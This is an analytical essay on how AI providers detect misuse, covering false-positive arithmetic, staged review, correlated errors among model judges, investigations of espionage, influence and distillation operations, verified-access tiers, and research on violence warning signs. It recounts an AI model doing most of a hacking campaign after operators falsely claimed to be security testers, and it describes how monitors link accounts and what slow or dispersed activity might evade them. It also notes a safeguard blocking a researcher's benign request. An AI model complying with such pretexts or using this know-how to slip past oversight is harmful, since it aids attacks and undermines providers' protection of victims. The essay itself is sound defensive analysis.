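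Small differences between innocent people also produce large differences in how often they are flagged. In another of Pollanen's examples, two neighborhoods of 100,000 people differ only in how closely the authorities watch them, which makes residents of one four times as likely to match any given indicator. That neighborhood receives about 23 times as many false alerts as the other. A chatbot might similarly flag crime novelists, security researchers, and people going through an ugly divorce far more often than other innocent users.

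These calculations assume that indicators match independently and that the threshold stays fixed. A provider can raise the threshold as a history grows, or count only the past month. It can also require the indicators to fit together, as the four questions about one judge did, which is a much stricter test than matching any fifteen out of a thousand. So the argument is much weaker against looking for a specific combination of indicators than against counting them.

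Reading a history as a whole has one statistical advantage over judging messages one by one. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages at random, a user who sends 100 of them has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once. A monitor that judges the whole account once has only one chance to flag that user wrongly.

### Screening in stages

No sensible provider would act on 9 million flags. Taipale grants that screening a whole population once yields mostly false positives, but calls it naive to suppose that real systems work that way. Real systems start with a group in which the target is more common than usual, apply a test that takes little effort, and look more closely only at the people it flags. Taipale also wants the results used as grounds for further investigation, never as proof or an automatic trigger for serious consequences.

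The effect can be large. Suppose each person the monitor flags in the hypothetical example goes through two further reviews, each with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate.

| After | Real cases still flagged | Innocent people still flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor | 891 | 9,000,000 | 0.01% |
| First review | 802 | 90,000 | 0.9% |
| Second review | 722 | 900 | 45% |

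The reviews miss 169 real cases, and people or software must carry out 9 million first reviews. But a list of about 1,600 people, nearly half of them planning violence, would be very valuable to the police.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, so that the first reviewer wrongly flags 1% of the innocent people the monitor has already flagged, just as he would with people picked at random. But those 9 million people are not a random sample. They include the thriller writer who asked which door of the courthouse is unguarded, and the reviewer reads the same words that made her look dangerous to the monitor. If the log doesn't contain the fact that would clear her, none of the reviewers will see it.

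Research on language models as judges suggests that their errors are strongly correlated. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical errors.

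If two reviewers have the same false-positive rate f and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that the second repeats a given false positive of the first is f + ρ(1 − f). With a rate of 1% and a correlation of 0.56, that chance is about 56%. If the errors of the monitor and the first reviewer were that correlated, about 5 million innocent people would still be flagged after the first review instead of 90,000, and fewer than one flag in 6,000 would be real.

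Adding reviewers of the same kind doesn't solve this. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one statement follows from another. Because their errors were correlated, the nine were equivalent to only about 2.2 independent judges, by the standard formula n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is their average error correlation. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

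Neither experiment involved suspected misuse, so the exact numbers may not carry over. Some mixtures of models work better than others. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models shared few errors with smaller open ones, and that adding five of the smaller models to a panel of six leading ones raised its effective size from 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. A human reviewer might also notice things that models overlook, but anyone who reads only the same conversation lacks the same facts.

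Waiting for repeated alarms has a similar problem. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies for network alarms, as an alternative to acting on every signal or ignoring them all. A monitor that keeps records could likewise wait until an account had set off several alarms. But a novelist who set off an alarm in March is likely to set off another in April because she is writing the same book, so the second alarm adds little evidence against her.

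A later stage helps most when it brings in new information. Jensen, Rattigan and Blau (2003), in *Information Awareness*, simulated a system that uses connections between people. The simulation had 1,000 groups of five, 2% of which were terrorist cells, and each person had links to others, half of them inside the group. A first pass scored each person separately. A second pass averaged that score with the scores of everyone the person had links to. The second pass did better at every threshold, because innocent people who scored high by chance mostly had links to innocent people with ordinary scores. A version that followed links only from the top-scoring 2% still worked fairly well, using the complete records of about 10% of the population.

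Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that the method gives almost no advantage against people who act alone, and that attackers who know about the system can avoid contact or add misleading links. The method also assumes that the first pass doesn't make the same mistake about several members of one group. They call this assumption "almost certainly false" in many cases, because friends and relatives tend to resemble each other. The simulated base rate of 2% was also 20,000 times the one in the ChatGPT example, so better ranking in the simulation does not mean that most flags would be right in that example.

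Staged screening therefore answers the crude version of the skeptics' argument, in which the police visit 9 million homes. But for rare violence, it gives a provider a short and fairly accurate list only if the later stages use evidence the first didn't have, and much of that evidence is outside the chat log.

### Harms that are more common

The numbers are very different for harms that many people commit. Here is the same monitor, with 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, at several base rates.

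| Share of users who are real cases | Share of flags that are real | False-positive rate at which half would be real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | about 1 in 1,000,000 |

In the top row, one further review would make most flags correct, even if its errors overlapped considerably with the monitor's. In the bottom row, even two fully independent reviews would leave slightly more innocent people flagged than real cases.

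The security writer Bruce Schneier has long used this contrast to explain why banks can find fraud by searching everyone's transactions, while intelligence agencies have little success searching for terrorists. In *How to Not Catch Terrorists*, Schneier (2007) says that data mining works when attacks are reasonably frequent and have a well-defined profile, and when false alarms cause little trouble. Credit-card fraud met all three conditions, with about 1% of American cards stolen and misused each year.

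That 1% counts victims' cards, and one criminal may use hundreds of them, so it isn't the share of chatbot users who are fraudsters. Still, fraud and scams are certainly far more common than planned attacks, and a provider that regularly uncovers them can collect confirmed examples. Wrongly flagging someone for fraud is also usually easier to put right. An innocent customer who has to verify an account loses a few minutes, but one reported to the police as a possible murderer could lose much more.

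The skeptics' conclusion therefore applies to particular kinds of harm. A monitor with a 1% false-positive rate might be quite good at identifying accounts that run romance scams but useless for identifying future assassins, who are much rarer. If a provider reported a single accuracy figure for "misuse", the common offenses would make the monitor look better at detecting the rare ones than it is.

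### People whom somebody has reported

Many threat assessors accept the skeptics' arithmetic. Allely (2022), reviewing the field's main reference work, *The International Handbook of Threat Assessment, Second Edition*, writes that accurately predicting whether an individual will commit targeted violence is probably impossible, largely because such acts are so rare, but that prevention is still possible. Education Next's *Predicting the Next School Shooting May Never Be Possible* shows that if one of 100,000 students were a future shooter, a test that was 99% accurate would wrongly flag about 1,000 others.

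The assessors' answer is that they don't test 100,000 students. They begin with one whom a teacher or a friend already finds worrying.

This matters because whoever makes the report has already done much of the sorting. A teacher meets hundreds of students and reports very few. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 100 of the people reported to a team is planning violence. The starting odds are then 1 to 99, and evidence that is 99 times as common among people planning violence as among others makes the odds even. The same evidence about a ChatGPT user picked at random would leave a chance of only about one in 10,000, because the starting odds are so much lower.

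The two sources are also likely to fail in different ways. A sister may report her brother because he has bought a rifle and stopped coming to dinner, neither of which he has mentioned to a chatbot. If his chatbot conversations are also about one judge's daily routine, her report and those conversations together are stronger evidence than two readings of the same conversation would be.

It is hard to say how much a report raises the probability in practice. Fein and Vossekuil remark that the overwhelming majority of cases known to the police end without an attack. This suggests that the probability often remains low, though some of those cases may have ended well because somebody stepped in. Assessors can tolerate a low probability because they don't have to decide at once who is an attacker. They can ask more questions, offer help, and close the case if the worry proves unfounded.

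A provider that scans all its traffic does not have this head start. Nobody has picked out its users in advance, so the probability that any one of them has malicious intent starts at the base rate for the whole population, and the monitor has to find the evidence that a worried relative would otherwise have provided. The sudden run of questions about the judge therefore leaves a much lower probability of malicious intent in a general scan than it would after a call from the courthouse.

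A provider could recover some of the advantage by examining an account's history only after something else has drawn attention to the account, such as a complaint, a police inquiry, or an open threat in a conversation. But it would then miss people whom nobody reports and who, like the attackers in Fein and Vossekuil's study, send no direct threat beforehand.

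## The case for tracking operations rather than judging individuals

A provider can also look for operations, meaning coordinated activity that is harmful regardless of who takes part, without judging any one user's intent. Someone who asks for an invented programmer's résumé may be a fraudster or a novelist. But if forty accounts are writing applications for the same six invented programmers, and real employers are receiving them, the provider only has to show that the requests belong to one project and that the project is harmful. It doesn't have to show that a particular person means to carry it out.

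Tracking operations avoids some of the problems with judging individuals. A second investigator can check whether accounts share a payment card, but inferring someone's purpose from their questions is largely interpretation. An operation that runs for months also leaves more evidence than one person asking questions during a bad week. OpenAI and Anthropic both employ threat-intelligence teams that work roughly this way, studying attackers' methods and infrastructure to recognize them again, as security companies have long done with hackers.

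### From a lead to a ban

An investigation starts with a lead, which may come from a classifier (software that sorts traffic into categories such as possible hacking), another company that has noticed the same people, or a suspicious post on social media. In a study of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic says it identified the accounts through both automated safeguards and its investigators' work.

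The investigators then look for other accounts connected to the first. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes this step in unusual detail. Distillation means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. It traced the accounts to the companies through internet addresses, technical data attached to the requests, and other signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other firms had seen the same actors on their own platforms. The accounts Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek also shared payment methods and sent traffic at coordinated times.

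Reused text can also link accounts. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its reasoning, a request anybody might make. Variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

Most such links can be innocent. Students in a dormitory share an internet connection, colleagues share a company card, and thousands of strangers copy the same prompt from a website. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, and two unrelated accounts have a one-in-a-million chance of matching on some combination of address, timing and wording. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so comparing every pair would turn up about 500,000 innocent matches. An investigator who starts from one suspicious account makes about a million comparisons and can expect about one innocent match. Software that clusters all accounts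 automatically has no such starting point, so it needs much stronger links.

Next the investigators judge what the accounts are doing together and how confident they are in that judgment. OpenAI once noticed that an account in a covert influence operation had posted images of the Philippine president that accounts from an earlier Chinese operation had also shared, but decided this was not enough to establish a connection. Investigators may also try to identify who is behind an operation, but they can ban the accounts without knowing.

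The provider then closes the accounts, and it may warn victims, inform the authorities and share technical details with other companies. Publishing the case can help other investigators recognize the same methods.

### The espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the operation against thirty targets mentioned earlier. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and the attackers broke into a handful. Anthropic attributes the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, but Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The operators told Claude they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defenses.

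Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. It does not describe the signal further, but the traffic was unusual. At its peak, the attack made thousands of requests, often several per second, a rate no human hacker could have kept up. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them. Its investigators used Claude to analyze the enormous amount of data.

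The investigators seem to have linked the separate sessions after they had a lead. The case is therefore good evidence that a provider can reconstruct a divided operation, but not that a monitor could have discovered this one by combining harmless-looking pieces.

The content of the sessions probably mattered most during those ten days. Claude had kept notes on the services it discovered, the credentials it collected and the progress of each attack, so that the operators could resume work or hand it over to another team. Those notes must also have passed through Anthropic's systems, which would have given the company a fairly complete record of the attacks.

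A real security firm testing thirty clients at once might produce very similar traffic, but its clients would have agreed to the tests. An investigator therefore needs more than the traffic pattern to judge an operation harmful. Permission is easier to check than intent, though, because someone can ask the client.

### The fake institute

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. The institute claimed on its website that Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky were members. OpenAI checked 36 of the site's articles and found that 34 had been copied from elsewhere. One, about migration, appeared under the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science. The institute also published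 a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia.

ChatGPT had not written the website. The operators used it mainly for short promotional posts and for replies to other people's posts, few of which would have looked sinister. Their instructions were more revealing, because they wrote them in Russian and asked ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clues that they were Russian. One operator's requests also linked a dozen Telegram channels that were presented as unrelated. The operator ordered logos for the channels, which were about Germany, the United States and other countries, and repeatedly asked for Russian summaries of what they were doing.

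Much of the remaining evidence was on the public web. An article about Germany referred to "the Svetofor coalition", apparently because a machine translator had left the Slavic word for "traffic light" untranslated. OpenAI combined such clues with what it saw in the accounts and concluded that the accounts very likely originated in Russia.

OpenAI could not determine how the operators were related to a few real people in Israel who may have represented the institute at conferences. Some of these people may have believed that the institute was genuine. Judging individual intent would have required settling this, but OpenAI could close the Russian accounts without doing so.

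A single user can sometimes reveal a whole operation. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes someone associated with Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT for help with a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The same user had also asked it to edit status reports on a much wider set of covert operations. OpenAI inferred a large and sustained effort to suppress dissent from those reports, without needing a statistical pattern.

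### The job applicants again

In its two case studies of fake job applicants, OpenAI doesn't explain what first led it to the accounts. The conversations matched the scheme's known habits, and those from different accounts also complemented one another. In the February 2025 case, OpenAI found that the applicants' documents, the invented referees and the recruitment posts seemed designed to support one another.

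The link was more direct in the June 2025 case, where apparent contractors used ChatGPT to write what looked like messages asking the core operators about pay and which false identities to use. A novelist could write such messages too, but would have no reason to send them to a second set of accounts producing the matching résumés.

OpenAI banned the accounts without establishing the operators' locations or nationalities, and it acknowledges that it saw only a small part of the activity. The operators had probably built AI into every step to save time, and OpenAI observes that this increased their exposure. Conversation content contributed more to detection here than in the espionage case, where the persistence of the traffic aroused suspicion.

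### Checking credentials

The hackers in the espionage case claimed to be security testers, and Claude had no good way to check. Supporters of verified identity would have the provider confirm such claims before unlocking its models' riskier abilities. The proposal mainly concerns dual-use work, where the same task can serve defense or attack. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) points out that a person who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in code could be planning to fix them or to exploit them.

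OpenAI began that program in February 2026. By April, the company was expanding it to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). The paper presents identity checks as a way to avoid deciding arbitrarily who may use the tools. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how verification affected responses in May. An ordinary user who asked for code to exploit a published flaw got a refusal or a warning. A verified defender got the code, but not help running it against a live website. A more permissive model, for specialists who had passed stricter checks, would also help run it against the site.

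Anthropic has offered three tiers since October 2026. The table follows Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. Penetration testing means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses.

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | What they must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analyzing malware, responding to break-ins, confirming that a flaw is real | Individuals and organizations | Identity or business registration, and a description of their security work |
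| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing, writing exploits | Organizations, for up to 75 users | Also, for example, a testing accreditation, or certified staff and proof that someone with authority approves each test |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations, for up to 25 users | Also permission to test such systems, and a review that involves the US government |

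Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Similar programs exist for biology. Organizations applying through OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* are asked to describe themselves and their proposed uses. Since September 2026, eligible organizations worldwide have been able to use a specialized research model (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026).

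With verification, the provider no longer has to infer from a conversation whether someone is a penetration tester, because an accreditation body has already confirmed it. But the provider still has to watch what verified users do. Anthropic normally requires participants to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, and OpenAI may restrict access to its most permissive models for customers who want no data kept.

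People with good credentials can still behave badly. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes an extortionist who claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies he had also broken into. Anthropic accepts bug bounty hunters into its lowest tier and treats their public profiles as evidence, so someone like him might look well qualified.

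Criminals can also exploit someone else's good reputation. In another case from the same report, attackers stole a victim's API key, a code that lets software use a model on the owner's account, and used it in attacks on other organizations for about three weeks. The requests would have appeared to come from the victim. Anthropic's program limits this risk by making keys expire within seven days, and from December 15, 2026, it will not allow keys at all.

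Strict gates also restrict honest users. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes asking Claude Code to look for interesting patterns in the new settings of a common programming tool. The system blocked the request and referred him to the verification form. An independent researcher who passes verification can still get only Defense Access, however skilled he is. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* states that Anthropic is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers, and that it considers the applicant's legal environment.

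Whoever controls the checks also has a good deal of power. In June 2026, at the Trump administration's request, OpenAI restricted its new model GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI objected to making this kind of process the long-term default.

Tiered access has a larger limitation, which is that most of the requests in question have no matching credential. A provider can ask a penetration tester for accreditation, but there is no equivalent for someone who wants a cover letter or asks when a charity dinner ends. Tiered access suits fields where honest users belong to recognizable professions and the dangerous abilities are specialized enough to withhold from everyone else.

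### People without a network

Tracking operations offers little help against violence by people acting alone, the kind that threat assessors worry about most. A man who plans to attack a judge by himself has one account and no accomplices, so an investigator will find no other accounts with matching messages.

However, a person working alone can still leave many traces. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic says that lone individuals can now sustain campaigns against many victims that would have required several skilled people a year earlier. One French-speaking operator, a suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters, used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and keys that developers had left inside. One person's activity can therefore look much like an operation, with infrastructure, stolen data and a list of victims. This also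 makes it harder to tell who is responsible, because sophisticated methods no longer suggest a government or a large team.

Detection therefore depends on how much of the project goes through the model. A hacker who delegates the entire job leaves a detailed record on one account. The man with the grudge needs a handful of answers and does everything else himself, so the provider has only his questions as evidence, and the base-rate problem applies again.

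Organized groups can also leave fewer traces with any one company by dividing their work among several. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company increasingly disrupts groups that appear to use several AI models. Investigators then depend on the companies sharing what they know.

Closing the accounts may not end an operation either. OpenAI exposed the Russian influence campaign "Stop News" in October 2024. A year later, its *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) described how the campaign had returned and was also making videos with other companies' tools. Anthropic says the proxy services behind the distillation campaigns replaced each banned account with a new one. Identity checks might slow this down. According to 新智元's *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？*, a Chinese-language article from June 2026, OpenAI accepts each identity document for verifying only one organization in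 90 days.

### How linking exposes individuals

Tracking operations can intrude on people even when it sets their intent aside. An investigator has to compare many accounts to find the few that belong together, and the links can identify their owners. Anthropic used technical data attached to requests to trace some of the distillation accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek. It attributed another campaign to Moonshot because the data matched the public profiles of senior staff.

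Anthropic had a serious reason to do this, but the same methods could identify a dissident who had taken care to stay anonymous. Some of the signals are also common among people who are hiding only their location from the provider. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, so the operators behind the fake institute used VPNs, which conceal a user's location. A Russian student who wanted help with her homework would also need a VPN.

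Innocent users may also be mixed in with guilty ones. One proxy network in the distillation case managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and mixed the copying requests with requests from unrelated customers. An investigator who treated every request from that network as part of the attack would misjudge those customers. Privacy-preserving analysis, which shows the provider overall patterns without identifying users, would not be enough because the investigator needs to know which accounts to close.

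### The operations nobody found

The published cases are all successes, and companies choose which to publish. Anthropic writes that the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has identified. Its study of 832 banned accounts is broader, but includes only accounts that Anthropic caught. Readers can't calculate recall from such a collection without knowing how many harmful accounts escaped, or a false-positive rate without knowing how many innocent accounts the same methods flagged.

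Investigators see only the operations they find, so they may conclude that operations are noisy, repetitive and careless, and misjudge what it takes to detect one. The espionage group sent several requests a second and still broke into a handful of organizations before Anthropic stopped it. A group that sent one request an hour, from accounts with nothing else in common, might have gone undetected.

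## Whether warning behaviors separate attackers from everyone else

The argument for reading behavior over time depends on warning behaviors being more common among people who go on to attack than among people who don't. Much of the research can't confirm this because it covers only attackers.

### Samples of attackers

Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues examined 55 lone-actor terrorists in *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation*. Most were poor at keeping their plans secret and leaked their motives and capabilities in many ways, usually months or even years ahead. This counts against the idea that lone attackers give no warning. But the study shows only how often attackers give such signs, not how many angry people with similar views talk the same way and never hurt anyone.

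The strength of a warning sign depends on how much more common it is among attackers than among comparable people who never attack. In the sample of mass murderers mentioned earlier, 67% had leaked their intent, but that figure alone is not enough to tell whether leakage separates attackers from everyone else. If 1% of comparable people who never attack say similar things, leakage is 67 times as common among attackers and is strong evidence. If half of them do, it is only about 1.3 times as common and is very weak evidence.

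Threats against schools suggest that the second rate can be high. *Perceived Proximal Warning Behaviors in Cases of Severe Targeted Violence* (Ahlig, Allwinn and colleagues, 2025) cites police figures for Berlin that amount to about one threat of serious school violence every three weeks in 2019. It counts 11 attacks in all of Germany between 1999 and 2013.

Some samples are even narrower. *Sharing information to stop mass shootings (SISMS)* (Schildkraut, Martaindale and Greene-Colozzi, 2026) covers 171 mass shootings by 175 perpetrators, all of whom had shown identifiable warning behaviors. The sample is sensible for studying what became of the warnings, but it can't show how many attackers gave none.

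Hindsight is also a problem, because a researcher who knows that someone became an attacker may read an ambiguous remark as a threat. Police also search an attacker's home, phone and diaries, which nobody does for an equally angry person who never attacked anyone. Attackers may therefore seem to show more warning signs partly because people looked harder for them. A comparison group doesn't solve this unless researchers know as much about its members as they do about the attackers.

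### People who made threats

Almond and colleagues avoided the difference in record-keeping by asking everyone the same questions. They surveyed people in the United States and Canada who admitted to making an explicit threat of violence between 2015 and 2020, recruiting them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for money. They left out threats made moments before an assault, so that other signs had time to appear. To exclude bots and careless answers, they asked at the start and end of the survey how the participant knew the victim, and dropped the 88 people whose answers differed. Of the remaining 257, 133 said they had later committed or attempted violence and 124 said they had not.

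The violent group reported an average of 5.3 of the eight warning behaviors, compared with 2.1 in the nonviolent group, a difference of about 1.4 standard deviations. (The paper gives an effect size of 2.31, which seems to be the standard deviation.) If the scores followed a bell curve, the AUC would be roughly 0.84, so counting the behaviors would separate the groups fairly well.

| Warning behavior | Violent group | Nonviolent group | Ratio |
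|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage | 61% | 14% | 4.4 |
| Novel aggression | 62% | 15% | 4.1 |
| Identification | 62% | 16% | 3.8 |
| Energy burst | 65% | 17% | 3.8 |
| Pathway | 68% | 19% | 3.7 |
| Last resort | 61% | 19% | 3.3 |
| Fixation | 67% | 31% | 2.2 |
| Direct threat | 83% | 73% | 1.1 |

The study's three strongest predictors are pathway behavior, energy burst and novel aggression. Leakage isn't among them, although it has the highest ratio. Almond and colleagues chose the three by stepwise regression, which adds signs as long as each new one improves the prediction. A sign can be left out because the others already provide the same information. On its own, pathway behavior multiplied the odds of violence by about 11. With the other two in the model, its odds ratio fell to 3.95, against 3.49 for energy burst and 2.91 for novel aggression. The 95% confidence interval for pathway behavior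 runs from 1.9 to 8.3, which includes the other two estimates, so the order of the three means little.

Because the signs overlap, their ratios can't be multiplied together. Multiplying the first seven ratios in the table would raise the odds that someone with all seven signs belongs to the violent group by a factor of about 7,000, but that figure would be correct only if the signs were independent within each group. In the violent group, any two of the seven had a correlation of between 0.40 and 0.62, and most pairs were correlated in the nonviolent group too. Almond and colleagues conclude that no particular combination of signs is a "silver bullet".

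The study has serious limits. Participants reported the signs and the violence in the same survey, possibly years after the events, and someone who remembers punching a colleague may also be more likely to remember thinking about him constantly. The definition of violence included shoving and spitting, although 24 people reported an attempted or actual homicide. Violence was also so common in the sample that even a weak sign could seem strongly predictive: 80% of the people who reported pathway behavior had been violent, but so had 52% of everyone surveyed. A ratio of about 4 might help a threat assessor decide which of several people who have made threats to see first, but it is far too small to pick out an attacker from a chatbot's millions of users.

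### School attackers and worrying students

In 2014, Meloy, Hoffmann and colleagues compared nine German school shooters with 31 students who had said or written something worrying but did not intend an attack. Pathway behavior, fixation, identification, novel aggression and last resort were all significantly more common among the shooters, and the differences were all large.

Leakage did not separate the groups, even though every shooter had leaked, according to Ahlig and colleagues. This is probably because the other 31 students had come to attention by saying something alarming. Direct threats did not separate people in the survey for much the same reason, since everyone in it had made some kind of threat. A sign that brings people to a team's attention can do little to distinguish them afterward. Likewise, if an AI company selected accounts for violent language, that language would be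 of little help in telling them apart at the next stage of review.

The samples are also very small. Even if all nine shooters showed a sign, the 95% confidence interval would allow for a third of shooters not showing it. If none of the 31 other students showed it, up to 11% of such students might still do so. A school team with a dozen cases could tolerate that uncertainty, but a provider needs to know whether 1 in 10 non-attackers show the sign or 1 in 100,000, and a comparison group of 31 is too small to distinguish those rates.

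### The TRAP-18 checklist

The Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol (TRAP-18), a checklist for assessing possible lone-actor terrorists, is the most thoroughly studied instrument built on the eight warning behaviors. To these it adds ten longer-term characteristics, such as a personal grievance, an ideology, a mental disorder and failure at work. An assessor marks each item as present, absent or unknown but doesn't calculate a total score. A cluster of the longer-term characteristics calls for monitoring, while a single warning behavior calls for active case management.

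Reid Meloy, who developed the checklist, writes in *Mitigating the threat of targeted violence* (Justice Trends) that his own group and independent researchers have shown it can distinguish attackers from non-attackers. The main evidence is a 2019 study in which he and others compared 33 lone attackers in North America with 23 people who had worried the police or mental health services but had not attacked. Pathway behavior, identification, energy burst and last resort were significantly more common among the attackers. Direct threats were significantly less common, and only 18% of the attackers had made one.

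Allely and Wicks, in *The Feasibility and Utility of The Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol (TRAP-18)*, point out that the two groups came from different periods and differed demographically. The sample was also too small to analyze people who had never meant any harm separately from people whose risk had been managed successfully, so the researchers counted both as non-attackers. A man whom the police talked out of an attack would therefore count as a harmless person with warning behaviors, which would make those behaviors look like less accurate signs than they are.

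A German study by Böckler and colleagues has the same problem with labels. It compared Islamist attackers with people convicted of nonviolent offenses, such as spreading propaganda or traveling abroad to join a terrorist organization, but nine people in the nonviolent group had taken part in acts of war or used weapons of war. Attackers still showed more of four warning behaviors: pathway behavior, last resort, energy burst and novel aggression. In a study of the American sovereign citizens movement, however, energy burst and novel aggression were associated with less violence, which is a reason not to rely heavily on either.

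Pathway behavior separated the groups in all of these comparisons, but this is expected because the definition covers planning, preparing and carrying out an attack. Anyone who completes a planned attack must have shown it. The finding is useful only if someone could have seen the behavior beforehand.

Allely and Wicks found 17 papers that applied the TRAP-18, six of them case studies. Meloy co-authored ten of the 17. All 17 looked back at past events, so none tested the checklist with assessors who didn't know the outcome.

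### Agreement between raters

Two assessors who fill in the TRAP-18 for the same person tend to give the same answers. *Application of the TRAP-18 Framework* (Brugh, Desmarais and Simons-Rudolph, 2020) applied it to 77 jihadist lone actors in the United States, Europe, Canada and Australia, using news reports, court records and other public information. All the raters assessed the same 20 cases, and their reliability score was 0.95, where 1 is perfect.

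This is a good result, but it only means that trained people interpret the same record in the same way. "Unknown" was one of the permitted answers, so the raters could also agree that the record lacked the information. On average they marked about half of the 18 items as unknown, including nearly five of the eight warning behaviors. They could not rate direct threats in 87% of cases, fixation in 81% or leakage in 71%. Even pathway behavior was unknown in 18% of cases, although everyone in the sample had planned or carried out an attack.

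The raters almost never had grounds to mark a warning behavior as absent. For pathway, fixation, identification and last resort, they never did so in any of the 77 cases. Public records may show that someone bought a weapon, but they rarely show that he didn't tell his friends about it. Under the checklist's rules, Brugh and colleagues would have recommended monitoring or active management in all but three of the 77 cases.

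How much a researcher finds also depends on the source. Abel and others studied 20 American school attackers and found pathway behavior in 15% and fixation in 5%. Ahlig and colleagues, who compare that study with their own, used police and court files and found both behaviors in all 11 attackers. They suggest that the sources may explain the gap, since their files were not public. If so, the public record misses most of what investigators can find, and figures from one kind of source are a poor guide to figures from another.

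### What people noticed beforehand

Ahlig and colleagues tried to remove one form of hindsight. They used the files on the 11 German school attacks between 1999 and 2013 but counted only behavior that another person had noticed at the time, excluding anything revealed later in a diary or confession. They then put about 1,100 of these observations in date order.

In every case, someone had noticed another warning behavior before the first leakage or direct threat. Fixation and identification usually appeared first, often years ahead. Energy burst appeared last, a median of 38 days before the attack. The first leakage came between 70 days and almost six years before the attack. A school that waits for a student to announce a plan may therefore miss earlier chances to help.

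But those earlier signs were often hard to recognize. Ahlig and colleagues found that an observer usually needed to know about the student's situation, such as a current crisis, to recognize a behavior as a warning. A boy who stops defending himself against bullies may have lost hope, or he may have taken his mother's advice to ignore them. The researchers counted such passivity as a possible sign of fixation on injustice. They also judged that 37% of the warning behaviors were noticeable but that nobody noticed them.

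Some of their early examples still rely heavily on hindsight. The researchers date one attacker's first sign of fixation to age four and a half. Many small children are preoccupied with something, and probably nobody could have told this one apart from the rest. Leaving out information that emerged later doesn't remove the hindsight if the researchers still know who became an attacker when they interpret the earlier behavior. Ahlig and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured how common these behaviors are among ordinary students, which a school would need to know before acting on them.

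Silence was not a reliable sign of safety either. Most of the attackers leaked their intent or made threats until the last day or so before the attack, but three had stopped well before then, one more than two years earlier. A monitor that lowered a user's risk rating whenever the user stopped talking about violence would have been wrong about those three.

### Posts, searches and chat logs

The evidence closest to what an AI company sees comes from online forums. *Online Signals of Extremist Mobilization* (Brown, Smith and colleagues, 2024) compares posts by 26 right-wing extremists with terrorism-related convictions and 48 people with similar views but no such conviction. The posts came from Iron March and Gab, two platforms popular with the far right, and the chat service Discord. *Assessing Violence Risk among Far-Right Extremists* instead compares far-right groups with a Mormon discussion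 site and a football forum. That comparison is much weaker, because a program can distinguish neo-Nazis from football fans without being able to identify which neo-Nazis are dangerous.

Brown, Smith and colleagues first had a coder read more than 32,000 posts by ten people from each group without knowing who had been convicted.

| Subject | Share of posts, convicted | Share of posts, not convicted |
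|---|---|---|
| Ideological and other debate within the group | 7.13% | 7.12% |
| Hateful content | 3.71% | 2.38% |
| Operational security | 1.56% | 1.10% |
| Offline action | 0.81% | 0.28% |
| Weapons | 0.77% | 0.06% |
| Threats of violence | 0.30% | 0.11% |
| Inciting others to violence | 0.28% | 0.32% |

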